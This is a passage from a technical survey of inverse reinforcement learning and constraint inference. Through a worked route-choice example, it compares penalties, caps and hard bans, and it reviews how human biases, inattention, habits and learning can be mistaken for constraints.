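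We can learn little from these results about rules that people sometimes break. Every true penalty was 50, about the same as for 12 straight steps, and detours on such small grids are rarely that long. A demonstrator with β = 1 who could save two steps by crossing a constrained square would do so about once in 10¹⁸ opportunities. In the grids where moves could fail, nearly all violations must therefore have been accidents. Glazier and colleagues describe their method as an adaptation of maximum causal entropy, but for these grids they print the 2008 trajectory formula, which treats agents as if they could influence random outcomes.

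To compare penalties with hard constraints, they convert each penalty into a probability that the action is forbidden:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(penalty − σ)/σ))

Here σ measures how much the rewards vary. A penalty of 0 gives 27%, and a penalty of about 1.4σ gives 60%, the threshold that worked best. These percentages can be used to rank candidates, but they aren't Bayesian probabilities, because they don't depend on a prior or on the number of demonstrations.

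### Probabilities over constraints

*Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar) infers a probability distribution over constraints from demonstrators who choose imperfectly in environments with random outcomes. The method can learn from incomplete trajectories and from isolated state-action pairs. The journal version, *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022), adds a variant that reduces computation by inferring constraints separately in parts of the environment and then combining them.

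Suppose the observer starts with a distribution over constraints that gives equal probability to three hypotheses about the short route: it is open, it carries a penalty of 4.5, or it is closed. With β = 1, the agent would take the long route 18%, 95% and 100% of the time under these hypotheses, respectively. After 20 long trips, the probability of a closure is 74% and that of a penalty is 26%. One short trip then reduces the probability of a closure to 0 and raises that of a penalty to almost 100%. The observer no longer has to conclude from the violation that the route is open, but only because the hypotheses included a penalty. Bayes' rule alone cannot preserve a hard constraint after a violation, because a likelihood of 0 gives a posterior of 0 whatever the prior.

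Papadimitriou and colleagues point out that a full distribution also shows where the observer is still uncertain and could ask for more demonstrations. A follow-up, *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024), uses people's rankings of groups of demonstrations and allows different margins between the groups. The margins give information about how serious each violation is. That could help at F, where the severity of the rule depends entirely on the assumed β, although people's rankings are noisy too.

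Other researchers have stopped trying to recover the constraint. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* argues against scoring a whole trajectory by multiplying the safety scores of its steps. With this approach, a trajectory of 20 steps that each score 0.9 scores only 0.12. An agent trained this way may become too cautious, and it has little reason to return to safety after one doubtful step. The paper's method evaluates single actions instead. It keeps the Q-values of actions in unfamiliar states low, but still rewards an agent for returning to states that the demonstrators visited.

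### When a ban, a cap and a penalty predict different behaviour

A penalty of 4.5 and a cap of 5% on short trips predict the same behaviour as long as nothing changes at F. But if arrival becomes worth 20, a traveller with β = 1 takes the short route on 20% of trips under the penalty and still on only 5% under the cap. If five of the next 100 trips are short, the evidence favours the cap by about 9,000 to 1.

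This test works only if the observer knows that arrival is worth twice as much to the traveller. Otherwise, the penalty can explain the five short trips just as well, because a traveller who doesn't care about the person at the goal has no new reason to hurry.

Removing the alternative can also distinguish a ban from a penalty. If a landslide blocks the long route and staying at home is worth 0, a traveller who obeys an absolute ban stays at home. A traveller who faces a penalty of 4.5 gains 8.1 − 4.5 = 3.6 by taking the short route and, with β = 1, sets out 97% of the time. But if the penalty were 20, this traveller would stay at home too. An observer can therefore tell a hard constraint from a penalty only if the stakes can grow large enough to outweigh the penalty.

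### A penalty that fits only one task

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether an observer could build the constraints into the reward function and use an ordinary algorithm for inferring rewards. This can work in a single task. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if a limit on expected cost meets a mild condition, a soft-Q agent subject to that limit behaves exactly like an unconstrained agent with a suitable penalty.

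The penalty is the cost times the Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the agent would gain from a slightly looser limit. For a cap of 5% at F, the multiplier is 4.5 at β = 1 and 2.1 at β = 5, the same as in the penalty calculation. But the multiplier depends on the task. If arrival is worth 20 and β = 1, the penalty has to rise to 6.0 to keep short trips at 5%.

A binding limit also hides part of the reward. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's smallest example, an agent chooses between actions worth 0 and 2, and may take the better one at most 75% of the time. Without the limit, an agent with β = 1 would take it 88% of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the limit would infer from the 75% that the actions differ in value by log 3, or about 1.1. One who does know can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1, because every larger difference produces the same 75%.

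They prove that the observer must identify the true reward function up to an added constant for the inferred one to predict behaviour correctly under small changes to the transition probabilities and arbitrary changes to the limits. They illustrate this with a 36-square grid where two areas have limits on how often the agent can visit them. One version of inverse reinforcement learning takes these limits into account and the other ignores them. Both learn from the expert's exact behaviour and can give any square a reward.

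In the original task, the version that ignored the limits had an error of 0.009, nearly as good as the version that was given them. The error ranges from 0 to 2 and compares how often the expert and the learned policy use each state-action pair. When the researchers lifted the limits, the error rose to 0.28 for the version that ignored them, against 0.02 for the other. The reward function learned without the limits still discouraged visits that were now allowed. This is good evidence that a penalty may not transfer, but because the better version was given the limits, the experiment doesn't show that an observer could have discovered them.

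### Safe behaviour without knowing anyone's goal

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, study a harder case in which the observer knows neither the rewards nor the constraints. The demonstrators have different goals but share the same limits on expected cost. For example, the observer sees some drivers turn left and others turn right, and then has to drive straight on without breaking the rules both groups follow.

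They first prove that ordinary IRL can be unsafe in this setting. Suppose the travellers at F are perfect optimisers with a cap of 5%. Their best policy is to take the short route on exactly 5% of trips. This mixture is optimal for an unconstrained agent only if the penalty is exactly 1.539, which makes the routes equally good. But then taking the short route every time is also optimal, and an agent trained on this reward may do that.

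This seems to contradict Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result that a suitable penalty reproduces constrained behaviour, but the two papers make different assumptions about noise. A soft-Q agent with β = 1 and a penalty of 4.5 has only one best policy, which takes the short route 5% of the time. As β grows, the required penalty approaches 1.539, and smaller and smaller errors in it push the agent over the cap. In the limit of perfect optimality, even the right penalty does not prevent the agent from exceeding the cap.

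Even with noise, people with different goals may need different penalties. For perfect optimisers with a cap of 5%, the penalty must be 1.539 if arrival is worth 10, and 3.078 if it is worth 20. With β = 1, the penalties must be 4.5 and 6.0. No single penalty explains both travellers' behaviour, even if the observer knows what each one wants.

Lindner and colleagues therefore avoid penalties. They use the fact that if two policies satisfy limits on expected cost, any mixture of them does too. If one traveller takes the short route on 2% of trips and another on 5%, every share between 2% and 5% must be safe. The observer then chooses the policy in this range that is best for the new goal. The guarantee doesn't depend on β or on the demonstrators choosing well. It requires only that each demonstrator stays within the limits on average, which allows an occasional short trip.

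The drawback of this approach is its caution. The observer reasonably cannot certify a share of 6%, but also cannot certify 0%, because the data don't show that the short route is the dangerous one. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

Lindner and colleagues show that the set eventually includes the best safe policy for a new goal if the demonstrators follow a noise model in which they choose whole policies by a Boltzmann rule. Their bound on the number of demonstrators needed is very loose. With one feature, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, it is about 81,000 for 95% confidence. In grids and a driving simulation, they report safe behaviour that transferred to new tasks, while methods based on IRL often performed poorly or learned unsafe policies.

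### The case for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that special methods for constraints are often unnecessary. In their setting, the observer knows the task reward r and wants to learn a cost function c. The usual methods nest three searches: for the best policy, for the multiplier λ that makes the policy respect the constraint, and for the cost function.

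They argue that the search for λ is redundant. An agent with multiplier λ maximises r − λc. If the set of candidate cost functions includes every positive multiple of each candidate, λc is also a candidate. The observer can therefore learn λc directly, by ordinary IRL with r as a fixed part of the reward.

Hugessen and colleagues compared this approach with a version of Anwar and colleagues' method on five simulated robots, mostly with limits on how far the robot could move in one direction. With some changes to stabilise training, their approach earned more reward before the first violation, by a statistically significant margin on all four summary measures. It also had significantly fewer runs with a violation on three of the four. But the two implementations used different algorithms to train the robots, and they acknowledge they can't conclude that ordinary IRL is better in general.

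For one robot, they also used data in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained at least one violation. Both their method and the constraint method learned policies with almost no violations. Theirs earned more in all three cases, but the difference was significant only at 20%.

Rule-breaking did not ruin the inference, which is encouraging, but the near-zero violation rates are odd. A method that matched demonstrators who violated the limit in 80% of runs should itself violate it often. Both methods may have learned a larger penalty than the demonstrations justified. That is convenient if the limit is known to be absolute, but misleading for anyone trying to learn how seriously the demonstrators took it.

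Hugessen and colleagues answer the objection that penalties don't transfer by arguing that the penalty can be rescaled. In a new task, one can treat the learned function as a cost and find a new multiplier for it. At F, this means raising the penalty from 4.5 to 6.0 when arrival becomes worth 20.

This reply works when there is one constraint and the user knows the permitted level of cost. It is less convincing with several constraints. Suppose the travellers also have a limit on crossing a bridge, but have so little reason to cross it in the original task that they never come near the limit. The right penalty for the bridge is then 0, and rescaling leaves it at 0. If a new goal lies across the bridge, the learned function won't penalize crossings beyond the limit. A method that learns hard constraints would also fail to learn the bridge limit, just as Scobee and Sastry's method failed to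 learn the ban on moving away from the goal.

### Several goals as a test

Demonstrators with different goals should make it easier to tell a shared constraint from a personal dislike. One walker may avoid a pond because he dislikes wet shoes, but if everyone goes round it, including people with good reasons to cross, a ban becomes more plausible. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* used this idea in 2018 for tasks with known costs, searching for a single forbidden region consistent with all the tasks.

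Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), by Shah and colleagues, has to infer the demonstrators' goals as well as the constraints. It sorts the demonstrations into groups, each with its own reward function. In 50 simulated data sets with two kinds of demonstrator, using two groups instead of one improved the results only slightly. The share of forbidden squares that the method found rose from 93.5% to 95.5%, and the share of its bans that were correct rose from 86% to 87%.

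The experiment is a weak test of whether MOCI can tell a constraint from a cost, because the demonstrators both disliked the water and were banned from entering it. MOCI inferred both a negative reward and a ban. But a demonstrator who disliked water would seldom enter it even without a ban, so the demonstrators' avoidance of water is weaker evidence that a ban existed. They also all travelled between the same two corners. A goal that made crossing the water worthwhile despite the dislike would have shown whether the ban had any additional effect.

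MOCI considers only squares that no demonstrator visited, so a single violation can remove a true constraint from its list of candidates. Shah and colleagues list the lack of soft and chance constraints among its limitations. If demonstrators break a rule on 5% of trips, a set of 20 trips has a 64% chance of containing a violation. Adding demonstrators with new goals makes the evidence more informative, but it also makes losing a true constraint this way more likely.

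The transfer experiment by Anwar and colleagues is more direct evidence. The imitation-learning method that did badly on the new robots adds the logarithm of a safety score to the reward, so it learns a penalty. But it failed by forbidding too much, whereas the calculation at F suggests that a fixed penalty becomes too weak when the stakes rise. The cause may have been poor training rather than the use of a penalty. Hugessen and colleagues' improved method did better than a similar imitation-learning method on the original tasks, but their main experiments did not move the learned penalty to a new robot and rescale it there.

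## Mistakes and ignorance that look like constraints

A Boltzmann traveller's mistakes are independent, so taking the long route today doesn't make the traveller any more likely to take it tomorrow. A run of long trips therefore soon becomes too improbable to explain as mistakes. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, ten long trips in a row are about 34 million times as likely if the short route is closed as if it is open.

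But people also have habits, weaknesses and gaps in their knowledge, which can make them avoid the same good option every time, so all ten long trips may have a single cause. If the observer's model leaves that cause out, recording more trips only makes the observer more certain of a closure that doesn't exist.

### A detour around temptation

If an agent discounts exponentially, with a fixed discount factor γ, its choice between \$100 on one day and \$110 on the next doesn't depend on how far away the two days are. Under hyperbolic discounting, the agent multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1+kd), where k measures impatience. If a step is a day and k = 1, \$100 now is worth more than \$110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but \$110 in 31 days is worth more than \$100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). After 30 days, the agent changes its mind and takes the \$100.

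An agent like this may or may not foresee its own changes of mind. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models both kinds. A naive agent assumes its future self will weigh rewards as it does today, while a sophisticated agent correctly predicts that its future self will discount from the moment of choice.

Suppose the goal G is a vegetarian café worth 10, and a doughnut shop stands at A, halfway along the short route. A doughnut gives a reward of 12 at once and a regret of −13 one step later. With k = 1, the traveller at the fork F values the café at 10/3 = 3.33 by the short route and 10/5 = 2 by the long one. The doughnut is worth 12/2 − 13/3 = 1.67. But at A, the doughnut is worth 12 − 13/2 = 5.5 and the café only 10/2 = 5.

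A naive traveller sets out for the café by the short route but ends up eating a doughnut. A sophisticated traveller knows that the short route leads to the doughnut, and takes the long route because its value is 2, compared with 1.67 for the short route.

An observer who knows all these rewards but assumes exponential discounting with γ = 0.9 would value a doughnut at A at only 12 − 11.7 = 0.3, against 9 for going on to the café, and so would see no temptation to avoid. With β = 1, the observer would take five detours to favour a closure of the short route by about 5,800 to 1. The detours are actually almost no evidence of a closure, because a sophisticated traveller who makes few random errors would take the long route whether the short one was open or closed.

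Observing more trips under the same conditions doesn't help, but observing a trip on a day when the doughnut shop is shut does, because the sophisticated traveller will then use the short route if it is open. Observing a naive traveller with the same tastes would also help, because that traveller would walk as far as A.

Evans and colleagues built a similar map with a vegetarian café and two doughnut shops. Their method starts with possible agents that differ in preferences, beliefs, noise and type of discounting, and uses Bayes' rule to find which ones fit the observed walks. In one test, an agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and made a detour to the café once. The method gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

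When 50 people judged the same three walks, 54% said that the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so this is weak evidence that most people would agree. The walks were invented, so the result shows how people interpret behaviour but not whether their interpretation is right.

In another experiment, people who had already seen the agent choose the café gave the highest ratings to explanations based on temptation. A different group, who had not seen this, wrote their own explanations and more often cited false beliefs and ordinary preferences. For example, one participant thought the agent had been heading for a noodle shop and found it closed.

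### Options the traveller never considers

In economics, a person's consideration set is the set of options they actually weigh up. In a 2014 model by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, a person notices each option with some probability and chooses the best one they notice. The probability of choosing an option is therefore the probability of noticing it multiplied by the probability of missing every better option.

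A traveller who always knows about the long route but notices the short one only 82% of the time takes the long route on 18% of trips, as does a Boltzmann traveller with β = 1. If the value of arriving rises from 10 to 100, the Boltzmann traveller's share of long trips falls to about one in 4.8 million, while the inattentive traveller's stays at 18%.

In 2021, Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl showed that asymmetric responses can also reveal inattention. For a Boltzmann traveller, making the long route worse by 1 has the same effect as making the short route better by 1, because the traveller's choice depends only on the difference in value between the routes. Someone who habitually takes the long route may not notice that the short one has improved, but roadworks on the long route could prompt them to check the map. If the short route is closed, neither change will make the traveller take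 it.

More trips by the same traveller help if each trip is a new chance to notice the short route, since the traveller will eventually take it if it is open, but they don't help if the traveller has never heard of it. Suppose 30% of travellers have never heard of the short route, and the rest are Boltzmann travellers with β = 1. Ten long trips by one person then favour a closure by only 3.3 to 1, and further long trips by that person add almost nothing. One long trip each by ten different people favours a closure by about 5,400 to 1. But if the short route is missing from the map everybody uses, even a thousand people may take the long route while the short one is open.

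Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when an observer is wrong about which options a person chose from. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they are the only ones the shopper notices. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper pack will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

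Freedman and colleagues ran simulations on four grids of 400 squares, some of which contained lava. The simulated person always picked the best route available to them, and the robot inferred rewards from that choice while assuming a set of available routes that differed from the real one in one of five ways. They then measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options.

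The median loss was zero for every kind of error, but the averages differed a lot. When the person's set lacked the best route, the average loss was 0.23 if the robot's set contained all the person's options plus others, and 2.06 if it lacked some of the person's options. The largest loss in the second case was 24.7.

The large losses occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. Suppose a traveller knows only a four-step route and a six-step route, and takes the shorter one. A robot whose map shows routes of two, three and four steps sees the traveller choose the longest, and concludes that the traveller likes walking. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest giving the robot a large set of options and checking it with the person. They tested only 24 cases of each kind, mostly with randomly generated sets, so the averages are weak evidence of how often real people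 cause such errors.

The advice to use a large set doesn't carry over well to constraint inference. Suppose the traveller knows only the short and long routes, but the observer's map also shows the three-step middle route. The observer expects an unconstrained traveller with β = 1 to take the middle route on 27% of trips, so ten trips without it favour, by 23 to 1, the false conclusion that it is closed. A map without the middle route would have avoided this error.

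Scobee and Sastry represent a constraint by removing an action from a state, and ignorance likewise removes an action from the options the traveller considers. A model without the short route therefore correctly predicts what the ignorant traveller will do, even though the road is open. No likelihood calculated from that traveller's choices can distinguish ignorance from a real constraint.

### Forbidden, impossible, unknown or unattractive

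If a traveller never uses the short route, the route may be forbidden, impossible, unknown or unattractive. Changing one thing at a time can show which explanation is right. The table assumes that the traveller is otherwise close to optimal and learns about any change that matters to them.

| Why the traveller avoids the route | Show the traveller the route | Make arrival worth much more | Lift any ban | Clear any obstacle |
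|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | No change | No change if the ban is absolute | Starts using it | No change |
| Impossible | No change | No change | No change | Starts using it |
| Unknown | Starts using it | Probably no change | No change | No change |
| Unattractive | No change | Starts using it if the gain outweighs the dislike | No change | No change |

The observer should point out the route before running the other tests. Announcing that a ban has ended also tells people that the route exists, and raising the stakes can prompt a traveller to search for alternatives, which would make an unknown route look like an unattractive one. If the traveller mistakenly believes that the route is closed, showing it on a map may not be enough, and the observer would then have to correct the belief.

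Watching is sometimes enough to tell why a traveller doesn't complete a short route. If the traveller walks up to a barrier and turns back, the route is closed and the traveller didn't know. If somebody else completes the route, a person of that ability can do it, but it may still be forbidden. The observer can also check the road or read the rules directly. But the observer has to learn something about the traveller to find out whether they don't know about a route or don't want to take it.

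### People who repeat their mistakes

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter who takes a slightly worse route to work four days in a row. An observer who knows the commuter's reward function and uses the usual Boltzmann model will still predict the best route on day five, with the same confidence as on day one. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that a person chooses a whole policy π, with probability

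P(π) ∝ exp(β × expected return of π)

and then keeps it. Past choices help to identify the policy, so they also help to predict the next choice. The model also needs a baseline distribution over policies, which determines how consistently people behave before rewards come into play.

In the extreme case, each traveller at F picks one route by the Boltzmann rule and always uses it. One long trip favours a closure by 5.7 to 1, and a hundred long trips by the same traveller favour it by the same amount. An observer therefore needs to watch more travellers to get more evidence.

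Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Each model had to predict a player's next action from the game so far. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted no better than random guessing, even though the researchers knew the goal of the game. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on recordings of other players, and it adapted to each player during a game of less than three minutes.

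This is strong evidence against independent errors in this game, where players often return to the same situation and repeat the same suboptimal move. It may be weaker evidence about tasks that people do only once. Laidlaw and Dragan also used the model to train artificial partners, which worked better with a simulated human player than partners trained with the ordinary Boltzmann model. Letting the partner remember the player's earlier actions made little difference, and they suggest this may be because partners with memory are hard to train.

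Similar paths cause another systematic departure from the Boltzmann rule. In the route experiment by Bobu and colleagues, 41% of people went left, whereas the rule predicted 23%. If five people went left, an observer using the Boltzmann rule would take this as evidence of about 1,550 to 1 that the right side was closed, but the observed rate supports only 86 to 1. Recording more people going left would make this overstatement worse unless the observer corrected the model.

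Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a mug. No computer can list every path the arm could take, so the inference has to compare each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. In a task where the mug had to stay away from a laptop, the Boltzmann model's results from a single demonstration depended heavily on the sample when it contained 100 paths or fewer. A model that gives less weight to similar paths was more consistent. But when the researchers combined all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the study can't show which model was more accurate.

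### Biases that reveal more than good choices

Systematic errors are not always bad for the observer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates agents with biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. Each bias changes one part of the Bellman equation. An optimist, for example, overestimates the probability of good outcomes.

One study generated 20 small random MDPs and measured how well an observer could identify an agent's reward function. When the observer knew the agent's bias, nearly every type of bias, at some strength, made the agent reveal more about its rewards than a perfectly rational agent did. The exception was a bias that distorts the size of gains and losses.

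In one simulation, a driver that planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars however much it valued speed, so its behaviour revealed almost nothing about that value. A driver that planned three steps ahead merged if it valued speed little and left the road to overtake if it valued speed highly. Watching the short-sighted driver removed half of the observer's uncertainty about the reward, compared with 0.3% for the far-sighted one.

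The same behaviour would help someone looking for constraints, because it shows that leaving the road is physically possible. A far-sighted driver would never have revealed this.

These advantages depend on a good model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues instead had the observer assume a Boltzmann agent with β = 10, the inferred rewards were sometimes worse than the observer's initial guess. In one grid, an agent that planned five steps ahead went for a nearby reward of 1 and ignored a larger reward of 4 further away. An observer who knew both rewards and looked for constraints would probably conclude that the way to the larger one was blocked.

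In many cases, an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. But all the agents were simulated and had one bias each. Real people may have several at once, and it isn't clear how an observer would find the right type.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning rewards from people's comparisons of two answers without modelling each bias. A language model estimates how likely each judgment is to reflect a bias, and the method gives a lower β to judgments that seem biased. In tests where the researchers made three quarters of the training judgments biased, models trained with the method chose biased answers less often than models trained without this adjustment.

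Lowering β discounts unreliable comparisons, because at β = 0 a judgment is a coin toss and carries no information about the reward. This doesn't work for constraints, because even at β = 0 each long trip doubles the odds of a closure, and ten such trips multiply the odds by 1,024. An observer who suspects that a habit caused the trips has to model the habit or leave the trips out.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

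The models so far assume that the demonstrator's policy stays the same, but a newcomer to a city may take the long route at first and discover the short one later. Suppose the newcomer initially picks routes at random and takes the long one five times. This has a 3% chance of happening if the short route is open, so the trips favour a closure by 32 to 1. An observer who assumes that the newcomer already knows the values and has β = 1 calculates odds of 5,800 to 1 for a closure.

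*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses two kinds of learner. The first is a no-regret learner, whose average regret per step falls towards zero. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action.

However long an observer watches such a learner, the observer is only guaranteed to find out which action the learner prefers. The proof considers a learner that always takes the same action. This behavior fits both a reward function in which that action is worth 1 and the others 0, and one in which all actions are equally good.

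Constraint inference can do better here because the observer knows the rewards. Suppose the traveller's total regret after T trips is at most 3√T. If the short route is open, each long trip adds 1.539 to the regret, so the traveller can take the long route at most 19 times in the first 100 trips and 194 times in the first 10,000. Taking it more often would prove that the short route is closed. But a traveller who never takes the long route provides no evidence that it is closed, because a no-regret learner has little reason to keep using a worse option.

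The no-regret assumption also rules out permanent ignorance. A traveller who tries the short route once, on the day of a flood, and never goes back will keep losing 1.539 per trip. The short route will look closed to an observer who started recording after the flood.

The second kind of learner follows the Boltzmann rule with estimated values that approach the true ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an observer can then recover the values of all the actions, up to a constant, from how often the learner takes each one. If the learner's total estimation error grows no faster than √T, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T.

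More data therefore helps with this kind of learner, but the error bound is loose for actions that the learner rarely takes. The bound also applies only after the learner has tried every action at least once, which cannot happen if a route is closed.

### Attention to some things and not others

A person may choose carefully in one respect and carelessly in another. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee. The person keeps the cup upright but pays little attention to how close it gets to a laptop. They give each feature of the task its own rationality parameter:

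P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …)

Here φᵢ(τ) measures feature i along the trajectory τ, θᵢ is how much the person cares about the feature, and βᵢ is how much they attend to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects behaviour, so no number of similar demonstrations can show whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or forgot about it.

An observer can infer a false constraint when a person pays more attention to something than the observer assumes. Suppose that passing near the laptop lowers the reward by 1 and the observer assumes β = 1 for everything. The observer then expects an unconstrained person to pass near it in 27% of demonstrations. If the person's real β for the laptop is 5, this happens less than 1% of the time. Fifteen demonstrations will probably include no such case, and the observer will then favour a ban by 110 to 1.

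Merker and colleagues have the robot look for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, use a language model to discard irrelevant ones, and tell the person which feature it is unsure about. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, new demonstrations after this explanation raised the quality of the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality fell by 0.018 when people gave extra demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when they watched the robot carry out what it had learned.

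The effects are small, and the explanation always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it. But the study supports the idea that pointing out what is missing is more useful than collecting more of the same data. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows people two trajectories and asks which they prefer, concentrating on the neglected features. In simulations with few questions, this improved results by up to 30.8% over a standard method of choosing questions. The robot could test for a false ban in a similar way, by asking whether a trajectory close to the laptop would be unacceptable or just slightly worse.

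### When every explanation fits

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that an observer cannot avoid choosing a model of human error by considering all possible models and preferring the simplest explanation. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The observer knows the policy completely and wants to infer p and R from it.

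Any reward function fits, because there is always a planner that ignores rewards and produces the observed policy. For a traveller who always takes the long route, the possible explanations include:

- The traveller has no goals and follows a fixed habit.
- The traveller wants to take each step for its own sake, and always does what is immediately most rewarding.
- The traveller wants to avoid each of those steps, and always does what is immediately least rewarding.

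These explanations are absurd but simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program can calculate the policy from any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour, and it needs only a few more lines of code to turn the policy into any of these three explanations. So none of them can be much more complex than the simplest explanation that fits.

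A more realistic explanation has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large each bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot of extra information, partly because people disagree about what is rational.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the result fails in some artificial languages, and assume a language in which basic operations such as reversing a sign take little code. They also only conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex. But part of their argument doesn't need this conjecture. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost no complexity, so simplicity can't distinguish a person who pursues a goal from one who wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

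Another reply is that many biases may be sensible ways to use limited time and brainpower, which would narrow down the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that working this out seems extremely difficult in practice and assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

A third approach starts with a planner close to noisy rationality and adjusts it to fit the data. This accepts their main conclusion, because the starting point is an assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour. They call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. They call an early attempt at this approach promising, although Chan and colleagues report that its benefit was very limited.

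The argument extends to constraints. Suppose the observer can also choose which actions are unavailable, and rules out every action the traveller doesn't take. Only one action then remains in each state, so any planner with any reward function produces the observed policy. This explanation is also easy to compute from the policy, so a preference for short programs won't exclude it. Maximum likelihood gives the same solution when the observer can forbid any set of state-action pairs.

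Scobee and Sastry avoid this result by fixing the reward function and the noise model in advance, and by adding constraints sparingly. Fixing the reward function alone isn't enough. If arrival is worth 10, a traveller who always takes the long route could be a good planner whose short route is closed, or a bad planner who could have taken it. We couldn't tell which even if we knew the traveller's complete policy.

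Physical constraints are easier to check than goals because they exist outside the traveller's head. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer learns only from the person's behaviour, but an observer who suspects that the short route is closed can go and look.
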